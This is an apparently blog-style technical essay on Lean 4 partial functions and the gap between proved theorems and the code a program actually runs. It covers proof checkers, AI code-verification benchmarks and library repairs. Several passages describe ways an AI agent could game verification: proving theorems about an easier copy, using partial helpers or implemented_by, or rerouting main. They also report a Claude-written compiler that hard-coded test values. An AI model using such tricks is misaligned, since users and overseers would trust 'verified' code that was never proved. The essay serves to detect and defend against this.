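- A crash in the code that reads ZIP archives. A ZIP file states how large its compressed contents are, and lean-zip asked for that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file. A 156-byte file that claimed to contain exabytes of data made the program run out of memory.

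`Archive.lean`, the file with the archive code, has no theorems, which the post gives as the reason verification missed the crash. The post doesn't mention partial functions. The function that crashed, also called `readExact`, is an ordinary `def`, but the code quoted in the post contains a `while` loop. The README of kim-em's *lean-zip* lists Lean versions 4.20.0 to 4.29.0-rc1 as tested. These all predate Lean 4.31.0, so the loop ran through a partial function.

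The crash came from a missing check in unverified code, not from the partial function involved. The program ran out of memory when it requested an impossible amount of data, and a total loop making the same request would have crashed in the same way. There was no model function, and no theorem that a reader could have mistaken for one about the archive code.

Partial loops did get in the way elsewhere in the project. *Lean 4 Fuel Induction and Loop Invariant Patterns* is a set of instructions for AI agents, and a listing for it, *lean-fuel-induction*, links to lean-zip's repository as the source. It catalogues the loops that proofs couldn't easily unfold. Many are `for` loops over a range, which are awkward in proofs but total. The `while` loops were the partial ones. Two functions in the catalogue were blocking theorems, and both contained a `while` loop. One of them builds a decoding table,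 and the theorem about the table's size still rested on `sorry`. The other is the top-level function for decompressing Zstandard data. (That code has since moved to a separate project, kim-em's *lean-zstd*.)

The instructions recommend rewriting these loops, one function at a time, as recursion that Lean accepts as total. They advise leaving a loop alone if no theorem requires reasoning about its internals. They include `deflateStored`, which also uses `while`, in that group and note that it has no specification. The `sorry` showed that a proof was missing until someone rewrote the loop, whereas a proof about a copy of the code would have removed the `sorry` while leaving the code that runs unproved.

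Users of lean-zip can also run unproved code for a reason unrelated to `partial`. The README describes the library as Lean bindings for zlib and Zstandard, and its examples call `Zlib.compress`. The round-trip theorem is about `ZlibEncode.compress`, from the native Lean version. Someone who hears that lean-zip is verified and copies the README's example will apparently run the original C code.

### How common is the pattern?

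Nobody appears to have measured how often Lean programs run a partial function while their theorems are about a different one. The evidence that this happens in AI-written code is indirect. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, lists `partial` in its prompt among the ways a model might cheat, next to `sorry` and `axiom`. *Maestro* (2026), a system of cooperating agents, forbids its coding agent to write `partial def`, and explains that recursion needs termination the kernel can check and equations that proofs can use. Both papers evidently anticipate that models might use the keyword, but neither reports how often models did, or how often a proof about a copy of the function followed.

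### The case for separate models

Keeping the model separate from the code that runs is a normal way to verify software. De Moura argues that an inefficient program can serve as a specification if it is obviously correct. A person writes the simple version with an AI's help, then the AI writes a fast version and proves the two equivalent.

De Moura (2026) gave an example in *Lean*, a talk from March 2026. He wrote a three-line function that applies `f` to every value in a binary tree, then asked an AI for a tail-recursive version, which keeps its own list of unfinished work instead of using the call stack. The AI produced about 70 lines of code and proof. It used two functions that call each other, `mapGo` to go down the tree and `mapBack` to come back up. Lean can't automatically prove that these functions terminate, because the list of unfinished work grows and shrinks as the program runs.

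Many programmers would type `partial` at this point. The AI supplied a measure instead. While `mapGo` is working on a tree t, the measure is

4 · size(t) + weight(stack) + 1,

where size(t) counts the nodes in t. Each stack entry that still has a subtree r to visit weighs 4 · size(r) + 3, and every other entry weighs 1. Suppose that `mapGo` reaches a node with subtrees l and r, and that the stack weighs w. The measure is then

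4(1 + size(l) + size(r)) + w + 1 = 4 · size(l) + 4 · size(r) + w + 5.

`mapGo` puts r on the stack and moves on to l, which makes the measure

4 · size(l) + (4 · size(r) + 3 + w) + 1 = 4 · size(l) + 4 · size(r) + w + 4.

It has gone down by one, as it does in the other kinds of step, so the process ends. Because both functions are total, the AI could prove that the fast version always gives the same result as the simple one. If it had marked them `partial`, it could not have proved that theorem, and the 70 lines would have had the same status as `sumToFast`.

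Sometimes a proof of equivalence isn't practical because the production code isn't in Lean. Cedar, Amazon's language for access policies, runs in Rust, and its theorems cover a separate Lean model about a tenth of the size. According to de Moura, Cedar's developers check the Rust code against the model with about 100 million differential tests every night, giving both versions the same random input and comparing the answers. They release a version of Cedar only when the model, the proofs and the tests are all up to date.

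### What tests of the runtime function can show

The same kind of test takes one line in Lean:

```lean
#eval (List.range 100).filter fun n => sumToFast n 0 != sumTo n
```

This lists the numbers below 100 for which the functions disagree. The result is every number from 1 to 99, so almost any test would have caught the bug. Calling `sortLoop` on a single list also reveals that the call never finishes, which the types and theorems about `sortLoop` could not have shown.

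Tests are much worse at finding rare errors. If two functions disagree on one input in a billion, 100 million random tests have only about a 10 percent chance of finding a disagreement. If they disagree on only one particular 64-bit number, running 100 million tests every night would take about 500 million years, on average, to hit it. Good testers therefore choose awkward values. The overflow in Lean's runtime happened only when the requested size was within a few bytes of 2⁶⁴, and Claude's attack on lean-zip included 48 hand-written exploit files as well as random changes.

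No number of tests can prove that a partial function always terminates. If a test times out, the function may be in an endless loop or just slow. Differential tests also can't find a mistake that the model and the runtime function share, because the two will agree on every input. This can happen if the author misunderstood the task when writing both.

De Moura also objects to relying on tests when AI writes the code, because a system that optimises for passing tests can overfit to them. He says that a C compiler written by Claude hard-coded values to satisfy its test suite. By contrast, he writes that "a proof cannot be gamed" because it covers all inputs. This is true of the function named in the theorem, but `two_mul_sumTo` covers every input of `sumTo` and the program still prints 54. An agent that can choose which function the theorem is about can satisfy the proof checker without fixing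 the program.

Separate models are also harder to defend when both functions are in Lean. Cedar's developers have a reason to run Rust, and they can't state its equivalence to the model as a simple equation between two Lean functions. For `sumToFast`, the only obstacle to such an equation is a termination proof that Lean could probably find by itself. Leaving a function partial is easier to justify for a server loop that never ends, or for a search whose termination nobody knows how to prove. Even then, readers need to be told about the gap. For a corrected `sumToFast`, it would be enough to write that the theorems are about `sumTo`, that the program calls `sumToFast`, and that the two agreed on every n up to 10,000 when last tested.

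## Do proof checkers and code-generation benchmarks notice partial functions?

If the programmer leaves that note out of `sumTo`, readers have to find the gap themselves, because Lean's standard checking tools won't point it out. SafeVerify, a third-party checker, can reject partial functions, but only if the user turns that option on. Benchmarks for AI-written code rely mostly on their prompts and on how they state their theorems.

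### What the standard checks cover

The Lean Language Reference recommends a series of increasingly strict checks for proofs. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs as malicious, along with code written to deceive. All the checks concern whether a theorem has a valid proof. None of them covers what the theorem means or which function a compiled program calls.

The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. The manual advises readers to accept three axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, and to be wary of any others. The report for `two_mul_sumTo` can't reveal `sumToFast`, because the theorem doesn't depend on it. The theorem `sortLoop_sorted` does depend on a partial function, but the report doesn't list that function because it is an opaque constant, not an axiom. At most, the report may include `Classical.choice`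 because Lean used it to construct the function's stand-in value. Much of ordinary mathematics in Lean uses the same axiom, so its presence doesn't indicate a partial function.

A separate program, lean4checker, reads a project's declarations from the `.olean` files where Lean stores them and checks each one with the kernel again. This catches code that adds a theorem to the project without a kernel check. It would accept `sumToFast`, because the function's stand-in value has the right type.

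The lean4checker tool also doesn't compare a theorem with what the user wanted to prove. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) uses one line to redefine addition on natural numbers as multiplication. The statement `1 + 0 = 0` then has a valid proof, which passes both lean4checker and the axiom report. Mario Carneiro added that checking an `.olean` file on its own isn't enough, since the file could be empty.

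The strictest tool in the manual, comparator, does make this comparison. The user writes the intended statement in a trusted "challenge" file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it as text, checks it with the kernel and compares the proved statement with the challenge. Replying to Hanson (2026) in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, Henrik Böving explained that comparator uses the export step because it treats even the `.olean` files as hostile. Loading one means following memory addresses that an attacker may have chosen.

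None of this protects a user who writes the wrong challenge. If the challenge contains `sumTo` and its formula, the submission passes and the program still prints 54. If the challenge instead states the formula for `sumToFast n 0`, no valid proof exists while the function is partial, so the author has to deal with the function that runs. The problem with `sortLoop` is harder to catch. The theorem that its output is in order is about the function that runs, and it has a valid proof. All three tools therefore accept it, even though the function never returns.

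These tools also rule out native evaluation, the only method that can prove results such as `nextPrime 7 = 11`. According to the manual, external checkers can't check proofs that use it because they don't have access to Lean's compiler.

### SafeVerify's ban on partial functions

A developer who goes by GasStationManager wrote SafeVerify to judge Lean code from untrusted authors, including AI models. It takes two compiled files, a *target* and a submission. The target contains the required functions and theorems, with `sorry` wherever the submitter must fill something in. SafeVerify replays both files through the kernel, then checks that everything in the target also appears in the submission with the same name and type, and that the submission uses only the three standard axioms. According to its README, the tool judges submissions for a site of coding challenges and for a marketplace that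 offers bounties for theorems.

For coding challenges, GasStationManager wanted submitted functions to be executable, and so banned the keyword `noncomputable`, which marks definitions that Lean can't compile. In Rute's discussion, Niels Voss showed that this wasn't enough. Suppose a teacher asks for a program that takes a number and returns a larger prime. A student who doesn't want to write one can first prove, without giving an algorithm, that a suitable function exists. Written out in Lean, with a dummy argument, the rest of the trick looks like this:

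```lean
abbrev PrimeFinder :=
  { f : Nat → Nat // ∀ n, n < f n ∧ Nat.Prime (f n) }

instance : Nonempty PrimeFinder := ...  -- no algorithm needed

partial def finder (u : Unit) : PrimeFinder := finder u
```

`finder ()` has exactly the type the teacher asked for, and the code doesn't contain the word `noncomputable`. Running it produces no result, and it might not even hang predictably. Voss recalled a bug in which the C compiler removed an infinite loop and left the program's behaviour undefined.

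Rute objected that the student doesn't need `partial`. The library function `Nat.find` searches upwards for the smallest number with a given property, once someone has proved that such a number exists. GasStationManager replied that `Nat.find` at least gives a program that runs, if slowly. An endless loop that satisfies the type is worse, so SafeVerify was supposed to reject partial functions as well.

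The ban didn't work until 5 January 2026, when GasStationManager discovered the reason in Hanson's discussion. SafeVerify looked for partial definitions after the replay, but the replay leaves them out. The replay must keep the opaque constant, since other declarations refer to it, so it presumably omits the auxiliary definition that contains the recursion. Without that definition, the check can't distinguish a partial function from any other opaque constant.

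GasStationManager moved the check before the replay. Rute then asked what harm partial functions did, since someone might want to use one in a custom proof tactic. Aaron Liu answered that they cause no soundness problems, and that a tactic may use any function as long as the proofs it produces don't contain the bad ones. GasStationManager agreed that `partial` has a legitimate use in tactics and said most people now used SafeVerify to check pure proofs. About six hours after the repair, the check became optional.

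Users now have to set the flag `--disallow-partial` to ban partial functions. The README documents the flag, but its list of checks still describes the ban as automatic. Someone who reads only the list could wrongly conclude that a submission that passed the checks contains no partial functions.

The flag's ban shouldn't affect partial functions in libraries, including the one behind `while` loops before Lean 4.31.0, because by default SafeVerify replays only the submitted file and not the files it imports. The README lists special versions of SafeVerify for Lean 4.9.0, 4.14.0, 4.15.0 and 4.20.0. With any of these, a submission could contain an endless `while` loop without declaring a partial function of its own.

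SafeVerify also doesn't look for the attribute `implemented_by`, which can separate the theorem from the running code even when both use the same name:

```lean
def sumToRun (n : Nat) : Nat := sumToFast n 0

@[implemented_by sumToRun]
def sumTo : Nat → Nat
  | 0     => 0
  | n + 1 => sumTo n + (n + 1)
```

If `main` now prints `sumTo 10`, the output is still 54. `--disallow-partial` would reject this file because of `sumToFast`, but a total function with the same bug would pass. The README recommends searching the source for such attributes because they are hard to detect in compiled files. Voss pointed out that Lean's libraries contain hundreds of these replacements, and that Lean doesn't track them as it tracks axioms.

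### Searching a program for partial functions

SafeVerify's option rejects a file for any partial function, including one that the program never calls. A more precise tool would start from the program. The axiom report already uses a suitable method, since the code behind it goes through terms recursively. A search for partial functions could work like this:

1. Start with a list that contains only `main`.
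2. Take a constant from the list and look up its definition. Add every constant mentioned there that the search hasn't visited yet.
3. If the constant is opaque and has an auxiliary definition with the recursion in it, report it as partial and continue the search inside that auxiliary definition.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

Step 3 needs the auxiliary definition because the kernel's value for a partial function is only the stand-in. A search that followed the stand-in would miss everything the real function calls.

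In the example, `main` mentions `sumToFast`, so the search reports it. The user can then run the same search from `two_mul_sumTo` and see that it reaches `sumTo` but not `sumToFast`. If the program uses a partial function that no theorem depends on, that function is a good place to start reading the code. The optional check that Carneiro posted in 2023 had a similar purpose.

A search that reports functions marked `partial` as possible infinite loops would often give false positives in ordinary Lean code, because such functions may be total. `nextPrime` always returns, and so would a corrected `sumToFast`.

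The objection is correct about termination but much weaker when applied to proofs, because Lean treats a partial function as opaque whether or not it returns. So the search results are best read as a list of functions whose code can't be used in any proof.

The list can be empty even if the theorems don't cover the program. In current versions of Lean, the search could find nothing in a program with an endless `while` loop. It would also miss a total version of `sumToFast` with the same bug. The author could then prove things about the runtime function, but nobody would have done so.

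### What the benchmarks forbid

The prompts for the AlgoVeri benchmark and the Maestro agents forbid `partial`. Two other Lean benchmarks have no such rule in their published task descriptions. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 programming tasks with tests and formal specifications, and *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adapts 161 problems from HumanEval, a set of Python exercises.

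| | Rule about `partial` | Who or what judges the code and proof |
|---|---|---|
| AlgoVeri | forbidden in the prompt | Lean, then a language model |
| Maestro | forbidden in the prompt | Lean, and a language model that has the same rule and runs tests |
| VERINA | none in the code-writing prompt | tests for the code, Lean for the proof |
| CLEVER | none in the main text | Lean |

The Lean prompt in *AlgoVeri* also rules out `unsafe` and `implemented_by`, but doesn't mention `noncomputable`. After Lean accepts a solution, a language model judges whether it implements the requested algorithm honestly. The judge's instructions mention `sorry`, `admit` and empty function bodies as possible tricks, but not `partial`. The list is explicitly incomplete, so the judge may still object to a partial function.

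Lean accepted 18 of the 77 solutions by GPT-5.3 Codex, and the judge then rejected half of those 18. The paper attributes such rejections to cheating and to models that verify a simpler algorithm than the one requested.

*Maestro* includes its rule in the prompts of two agents: one writes the code, and the other compiles it and runs it on test cases. The tests should expose an endless loop even if the second agent overlooks the keyword. The paper doesn't describe an automatic search for the keyword, so enforcement depends on a language model following instructions.

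Enforcing the rule early is useful in Maestro because other agents have to prove the theorem afterwards. If the code were partial, they would usually face a statement that Lean can neither prove nor disprove, and they could spend a long time on it. The prompt for one type of agent requires a claim of independence to come with two complete models, like the pairs of functions in the earlier `nextPrime` table.

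The rule doesn't seem to limit capable systems. With each of four language models, Maestro solved all 189 VERINA tasks and 75 or 76 of AlgoVeri's 77. Current AI can therefore write and verify total versions of almost all these algorithms.

In VERINA, a model can reasonably use `partial` when the task is only to write code. The prompt includes instructions to use modern Lean syntax and add comments, and the benchmark scores the code by running it on tests, where a correct partial function behaves normally. But the combined tasks also require a proof about the model's own code. Using `partial` in that code probably makes the proof impossible, and the code-writing prompt contains no warning about this.

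A solution counts toward CLEVER's main score only if Lean accepts its proofs. Thakur and colleagues also run tests adapted from HumanEval, but they leave the results out of that score because tests can't guarantee correctness. A programmer would be tempted to use `partial` on some of the problems. One asks for prime Fibonacci numbers, and nobody knows whether there are infinitely many, so a search for the next one might never end. Thakur and colleagues suggest giving such a search "fuel", a number that limits how many steps it can take.

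The vericoding benchmark, which has more than 12,000 tasks in three languages, also uses fixed templates. *AlgoVeri* reproduces one of its Lean tasks, and the template for that task has no rule about `partial`. A missing rule doesn't prove that a benchmark accepts partial functions, because its code can apply filters that its paper or templates don't mention.

### When the benchmark states the theorem

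The theorems in these benchmarks are a stronger defence against partial functions than the prompts are. Each benchmark states in advance the theorem the model has to prove, and that theorem names the function the model has to write.

In one AlgoVeri task, the function takes a list of integers and returns the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence. The theorem says that no such subsequence is longer than the result and that one of exactly that length exists. The line that begins the function's definition is fixed, so the model can't put `partial` in front of it. But it may add helper functions above, and one of those could be partial:

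```lean
partial def lisGo (seq : List Int) : Nat := ...

def longest_increasing_subsequence (seq : List Int)
    (h_precond : longest_increasing_subsequence_precond seq) : Nat :=
  lisGo seq
```

Because the model marked `lisGo` as `partial`, it can't complete the proof, even if `lisGo` is correct and no one checks for the keyword. Lean's logic doesn't rule out that `lisGo` always returns 0, which would be wrong for the list `[5]`, whose longest increasing subsequence has length 1.

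CLEVER's specifications take the implementation as an argument, which has the same effect. Their "program termination" clause is one of the trivial statements described earlier, so the protection comes from the rest of the specification, which defines the required result.

Weak specifications can produce odd results. Thakur and colleagues criticise an older benchmark, FVAPPS, for a task about the cheapest way to win an election. The task comes with four theorems about a function that returns a natural number:

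- The result is at least 0.
- The result is at most the sum of all the prices.
- If the first number in every voter's entry is 0, the result is 0.
- For one particular voter, the result is 0.

A function that ignores its input and returns 0 satisfies all four, which was their complaint. A correct algorithm marked `partial` would fail. Only the first could be proved for it, because the other three are false for a function that always returns 1.

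A solution with a partial helper can satisfy a fixed theorem in one way, by putting the specification in the helper's result type. AlgoVeri's sample solution for linear search has a total helper of this kind, which returns a position in an array together with a proof that the position is correct. The main function returns the position, and the required theorem follows from the proof. To cheat, a model could give a partial helper the same result type, have it do nothing but call itself, and prove separately that a correct position exists. Lean would accept the theorem even though the function would never return.

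This is the same as Voss's homework trick, and it would save the most work on the hardest tasks. AlgoVeri, for example, includes a problem about the greatest possible flow through a network. Proving that a particular algorithm finds the greatest flow is much harder than proving that one exists, which only requires knowing that the possible values are whole numbers with an upper bound. For tasks like this, a benchmark needs either an enforced ban on the trick or a test that runs the code.

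### When the agent states the theorem

Outside benchmarks, a user may ask an agent for a verified program. The agent then chooses the function, the theorem and the code that `main` calls, and nothing requires the theorem to be about that code. In Rute's discussion, GasStationManager worried that a model might one day exploit a flaw in a proof checker to claim that its code does one thing while the code does another. The `sumTo` program shows that such a mismatch can occur without a flaw in the checker. If training rewards a model for each theorem it proves, a theorem about a copy that is easier to reason about gets the same reward as one about the code that runs.

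VERINA and CLEVER both have tasks in which the model writes its own specification, but they require the proof about the code to use a human-written one. Ye and colleagues explain that a model could otherwise make the code and the specification equivalent by definition, which would make the proof trivial.

A user can take the same precaution with SafeVerify by writing the target file personally:

```lean
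def compute (n : Nat) : Nat := sorry

theorem compute_spec (n : Nat) :
    2 * compute n = n * (n + 1) := sorry

def main : IO Unit := IO.println (compute 10)
```

An agent could prove the theorem and still make `main` run a different function, even though both refer to `compute` in the target. According to a warning in SafeVerify's README, complete definitions in the target must stay the same, but a submission can change any definition that depends on `sorry`. This includes `main`, because it calls `compute`, whose body is `sorry`. An agent could define `compute` as `sumTo`, prove the theorem, and change `main` to print `sumToFast 10 0`. Without `--disallow-partial`, SafeVerify should accept the submission. With the flag, the agent could still use a total function that has the same bug.

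The README suggests making such a definition take the function as an argument, so that it no longer depends on `sorry` and its body has to stay fixed. Some code still has to pass `compute` to it, and the agent shouldn't control that code either. The simplest solution is for the user to keep `main` in a separate file that imports the checked submission, and to run the program at least once.

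## How can the lost theorems be recovered?

When Lean's developers introduced `partial`, they knew that another proof assistant, Isabelle, lets people define partial functions and still prove theorems about them. According to Lean's early documentation, which Salwen quoted in December 2022, the developers had no plans to build a similar framework, but users could build one with a tool that read the auxiliary unsafe definition of a partial function and produced a safe version. Salwen asked whether anyone had tried this, and nobody in the discussion named an attempt.

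Mario Carneiro, who called `partial` an incomplete feature in the same discussion, said a complete one would let people write a function with `partial` and later prove it correct on the inputs for which it terminates. Lean's library has come close to this since January 2026. Two other repairs work without the new library functions: removing the keyword, or checking the partial function's answers with a check that is proved correct.

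### Removing `partial`

If a function always terminates, the author can delete `partial` and give Lean a termination proof. For `sumToFast`, which stops at 1 without adding the 1, this takes one extra line:

```lean
def sumToFast (n acc : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n ≤ 1 then acc else sumToFast (n - 1) (acc + n)
termination_by n
```

The last line names n as the measure, so Lean has to prove that n − 1 < n at the recursive call. This is false when n is 0, because 0 − 1 is 0 in Lean, but the program makes the call only if `n ≤ 1` is false. Lean rewrites the `if` so that this fact is available as a hypothesis, and its arithmetic tactic should then be able to prove the inequality. If no single number decreases at every call, the author can use a pair as the measure. Lean's *Well Founded Recursion* counts a pair as smaller if its first component is smaller, or if the first components are equal and the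 second is smaller.

The termination proof doesn't find the bug, since a wrong function can terminate too. But the author now has the defining equation and can try to prove that `sumToFast` agrees with `sumTo`:

```lean
theorem sumToFast_eq (n acc : Nat) :
    sumToFast n acc = acc + sumTo n := by
  induction n generalizing acc with
  | zero => simp [sumToFast, sumTo]
  | succ n ih =>
    rw [sumToFast]
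    split
    · sorry  -- n + 1 ≤ 1, goal: acc = acc + sumTo (n + 1)
    · simp only [Nat.add_sub_cancel, ih, sumTo]
      omega
```

This equation fails at n = 1, so no proof can replace the `sorry`. The goal there reduces to `acc = acc + 1`, so the author can see which input goes wrong and by how much. Once the author changes the test to `n = 0`, `omega` closes this case, and the formula about `sumTo` applies to the function that the program runs.

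The equation also makes the original error provable, since `simp [sumToFast]` should prove `sumToFast 10 0 = 54` for the uncorrected function. Since version 4.27.0, the kernel can reasonably compute such calls too. According to the release notes by Lean (2026), a function whose measure is a natural number now recurses on a step counter in the logic, starting at the measure.

If a function may not terminate, an author can write `partial_fixpoint` after its definition. Lean's *Partial Fixpoint Recursion* explains that the defining equation can then hold without termination if some function satisfies it. In Bradley's discussion, Joachim Breitner wrote a version of the Collatz function `steps` this way, with result type `Option Nat`. He and Aaron Liu proved that it gives `some 6` for 10 and `none` for 0.

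A programmer can also give the function a step limit, or "fuel", and have it return `none` when the fuel runs out. The programmer can then prove theorems about what the function returns within the limit. Removing the limit from a theorem requires a proof that, for every input, some limit is large enough.

### Supplying the termination proof later

All these changes affect how the author writes the function. A *deferred termination proof* lets people run the function first and prove termination only if they want theorems about it.

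In Isabelle, the termination proof is separate from the function's body and shows that the body makes recursive calls only on smaller arguments. Lean has to work the proofs into the body. If a function on trees calls itself on every child in a list, for example, Lean rewrites the body so that each child comes with a proof that it belongs to the list. *Extrinsic termination proofs for well-founded recursion in Lean* (Breitner, 2025) worked out how to use a separate condition in Lean. Breitner gave up the idea because Lean couldn't easily generate the induction principles that people use to reason about recursive functions.

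In the chat discussion of Breitner's post, Robin Arnez left the termination proof out of the definition. Arnez's version ran as a partial loop, but its defining equation was provable for every input on which it terminated. Arnez used it to define a base-2 logarithm and proved that this logarithm equals the one in Lean's library.

Paul Reichert needed something similar for iterators, which produce values one at a time. The function `toList`, which collects those values in a list, required a proof that the iterator was finite. Lean couldn't always find one, for instance after someone filtered an infinite iterator. *Extrinsic finiteness proofs for iterators* (Reichert, 2025) proposed letting `toList` run without the proof and requiring it only for proving things about the list. The resulting library function, `WellFounded.extrinsicFix`, came out in Lean 4.27.0 on 24 January 2026.

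### How `extrinsicFix` works

Slightly simplified, its type is:

```lean
def WellFounded.extrinsicFix [Nonempty C]
    (R : α → α → Prop)
    (F : (a : α) → ((a' : α) → R a' a → C) → C)
    (a : α) : C
```

α is the type of inputs and C the type of results. The other arguments are:

- `R`, a relation between inputs. `R a' a` means that a call on `a` may lead directly to a call on `a'`.
- `F`, the body of the function. It receives an input `a` and a function to use for recursive calls. To make a call on `a'`, it must supply a proof of `R a' a`.
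- `a`, the input on which to start.

This is `nextPrime` in the new form:

```lean
def Next (m n : Nat) : Prop := m = n + 1 ∧ ¬ isPrime m

def nextPrimeFix (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  WellFounded.extrinsicFix (C := fun _ => Nat) Next
    (fun n next =>
      if h : isPrime (n + 1) then n + 1
      else next (n + 1) ⟨rfl, h⟩)
    n
```

The library lets the result type depend on the input, so `C` is a function. `Next m n` holds if m comes directly after n and fails the primality test. `next` stands for the recursive call. In the `else` branch, `h` is a proof that n + 1 failed the test, which the call requires. This definition doesn't prove that the search ends, but a program can still call `nextPrimeFix 7` and get 11.

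The relation R is *well-founded* if every chain of possible calls ends. For `Next`, the chain from 7 is 7, 8, 9, 10, and it stops there because 11 passes `isPrime`. An endless chain would require an endless run of numbers that `isPrime` rejects. Proving that `Next` is well-founded therefore means proving that there are infinitely many primes. Marking `nextPrime` as `partial` in the manual avoided this proof.

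Reichert's draft shows what such a function can mean in the logic. Its definition distinguishes two cases:

- If the recursion is well-founded, the result comes from `WellFounded.fix`, the operator that Lean provides for ordinary well-founded recursion.
- If it isn't, the result comes from an opaque partial function.

In the released version, the relation R determines which case applies. Lean's *Init.WFExtrinsicFix* contains this theorem for the well-founded case:

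```lean
theorem extrinsicFix_eq_apply (h : WellFounded R) :
    extrinsicFix R F a =
      F a (fun a' _ => extrinsicFix R F a')
```

This is the missing defining equation. Once somebody has proved that `Next` is well-founded, it gives

nextPrimeFix n = if isPrime (n + 1) then n + 1 else nextPrimeFix (n + 1).

Applying the equation four times proves `nextPrimeFix 7 = 11`. The theorem `n < nextPrimeFix n` follows by induction along the chain of calls. If n + 1 passes the test, the result is n + 1, which is larger than n. Otherwise the result is `nextPrimeFix (n + 1)`, which is larger than n + 1 by the induction hypothesis. For the partial `nextPrime`, Lean can neither prove nor disprove either statement.

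If R isn't well-founded, `extrinsicFix` is opaque and people can prove only trivial facts about it. This keeps functions like `bad` harmless. The body of `bad b` calls `bad b` again, so F would need a proof of `R b b`. If `R b b` holds, R has the endless chain b, b, b, …, so nobody can prove it well-founded and obtain the contradictory equation. The result type must still have a value because of the opaque case. Reichert listed this requirement as a drawback and saw "no way around this".

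### Termination on some inputs

`extrinsicFix` requires every chain to end, so it doesn't help with a function like `steps`. The Collatz process goes from 0 to 0 forever, so the relation for `steps` isn't well-founded, even though the call on 10 finishes after six steps.

The library has a second function, `partialExtrinsicFix`, for this situation. Its arguments are the same, but the proof concerns one input at a time. The proposition `Acc R a`, read as "a is accessible", holds if every input that a call on a may lead to is itself accessible. An input that leads to no further calls is accessible automatically. For `steps` we can work upwards:

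- 1 is accessible, because the function stops there.
- 2 leads only to 1, so 2 is accessible.
- 4, 8, 16, 5 and 10 are accessible in turn, because each leads only to the number before it.

The theorem `partialExtrinsicFix_eq_apply_of_acc` gives the defining equation at any accessible input. Applying it along the chain from 10 gives

steps 10 = 1 + steps 5 = 2 + steps 16 = … = 6 + steps 1 = 6.

The proof doesn't need the Collatz conjecture. Because 0 isn't accessible, the theorem doesn't give the contradictory equation `steps 0 = 1 + steps 0`. At inaccessible inputs, the function is opaque in Lean and behaves like one marked `partial`. This is close to what Carneiro described in 2022, except that programmers have to write the function in terms of R and F and can't attach a proof to an existing function marked `partial`.

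### The loop that still runs

A program can't run the two-case definition, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a relation is well-founded. As with `whileM`, compiled programs therefore run a different function, `opaqueFix`, which the library attaches with `implemented_by`. It is a partial loop that calls F and passes itself to F for the recursive calls.

Nobody can prove in Lean that the loop agrees with the logical definition of `extrinsicFix`, because the loop is opaque. People have to trust that it does, as with any use of `implemented_by`. But the replacement is made once, in the library, rather than in each program, and many people rely on it there and can review it.

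Reichert thought the replacement was safe when the recursion terminates on every input, because ordinary well-founded recursion also relies on the compiled recursion matching the kernel's version.

Reichert was more worried about functions that terminate on only some inputs. In Olšák's discussion in December 2025, he talked about Myopic, an experimental and more general design. He feared that a compiler optimisation, such as removing code whose result is unused, might delete an endless loop and let the function return garbage. If the same call terminated with a different result in the logic, the theorem would be wrong about the program. Reichert knew of no example, but the compiler didn't guarantee that this couldn't happen.

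Myopic also considered only the values that F returned. If a body made a recursive call and ignored the result, the logic might count the function as terminating even though the program ran forever.

Carneiro was less worried about the logic. In his model, a partial function stands for its body applied a fixed but enormous number of times, starting from a default value. If that number exceeds the depth of any recursion a real computer completes, every result of native evaluation fits the model. Kyle Miller still wasn't completely certain that proving `False` by native evaluation of such functions was impossible.

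The discussion records no final ruling, but the functions in the library seem to avoid both of Reichert's problems. Every recursive call in F needs a proof of `R a' a`, even if the call's result isn't used. The recursion therefore ends on any accessible input, and an optimisation that changes only endless loops can't affect the result. This is a good reason to trust the library functions, but it doesn't prove anything about the compiler.

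### Checking the answer

Sometimes it is easier to verify an answer than the function that found it. Suppose that `sumToFast` stays partial, with its bug, and that the program passes its result to this function:

```lean
def checkSum (n s : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  if 2 * s = n * (n + 1) then some s else none

theorem checkSum_sound (n s t : Nat)
    (h : checkSum n s = some t) : 2 * t = n * (n + 1) := by
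  unfold checkSum at h
  split at h <;> simp_all
```

`checkSum 10 (sumToFast 10 0)` returns `none`, because twice 54 is 108 and not 110. The theorem holds for every number s, so it doesn't matter where s came from. (With this formula nobody needs the loop, but for many problems, such as factoring a large number, checking an answer is far easier than finding one.)

*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a large program that uses this method. Axon compiles a small Fortran-inspired language to ARM assembly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote all the code and proofs in 34 days under Rinard's supervision. The project contains 30,997 lines of theorems, 5,680 lines of `def` and 750 lines of `partial def`. Rinard puts the ratio of proof to implementation at roughly four to one.

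The partial functions include the parser and passes that make the compiled program faster, for example by removing assignments that have no effect. Rinard didn't verify these passes or even read their code. Each pass returns a new program together with a *certificate*, which lists facts such as "at this point, x has the same value in both programs". If a checker accepts the certificate, Axon uses the new program. Otherwise, Axon keeps the previous one.

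The checker's correctness theorem covers every original program, every new program and every certificate. If the checker accepts, the theorem guarantees that the new program behaves only in ways the original could. If it rejects, Axon keeps the original program, so there is nothing to prove. Neither case uses any fact about the pass, so the proof holds for every function of the pass's type, as any theorem about a partial function must.

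The method makes even a faulty pass useful. An early version of one pass assumed that if a loop sets a variable to a constant, the variable keeps that value throughout the loop. This is wrong if the loop sets the variable to two different constants. The checker rejected the result for such loops, but the pass could still speed up the others.

### What the check leaves unproved

The proof doesn't show that a pass ever returns. Under Axon's *totality theorem*, the compiler produces assembly code for every well-formed program. But like the theorems about `sortLoop`, it would still hold if one of the partial passes looped forever and the compiler hung.

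The proof also doesn't show that the checker will accept the answer. If a pass always returned nonsense, every correctness theorem would still hold, and the compiled programs would only be slower. The checker can even reject correct answers. At first it handled only comparisons with a variable on the left, so it rejected valid certificates that put a constant there. Fixing this meant changing the checker and then repairing its proofs.

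The theorems also don't cover the parser or the code that prints the assembly as text, and they depend on a model of the processor. Testing found that Axon was storing values in a register that macOS reserves, an error the proofs could easily have missed.

### What each repair costs

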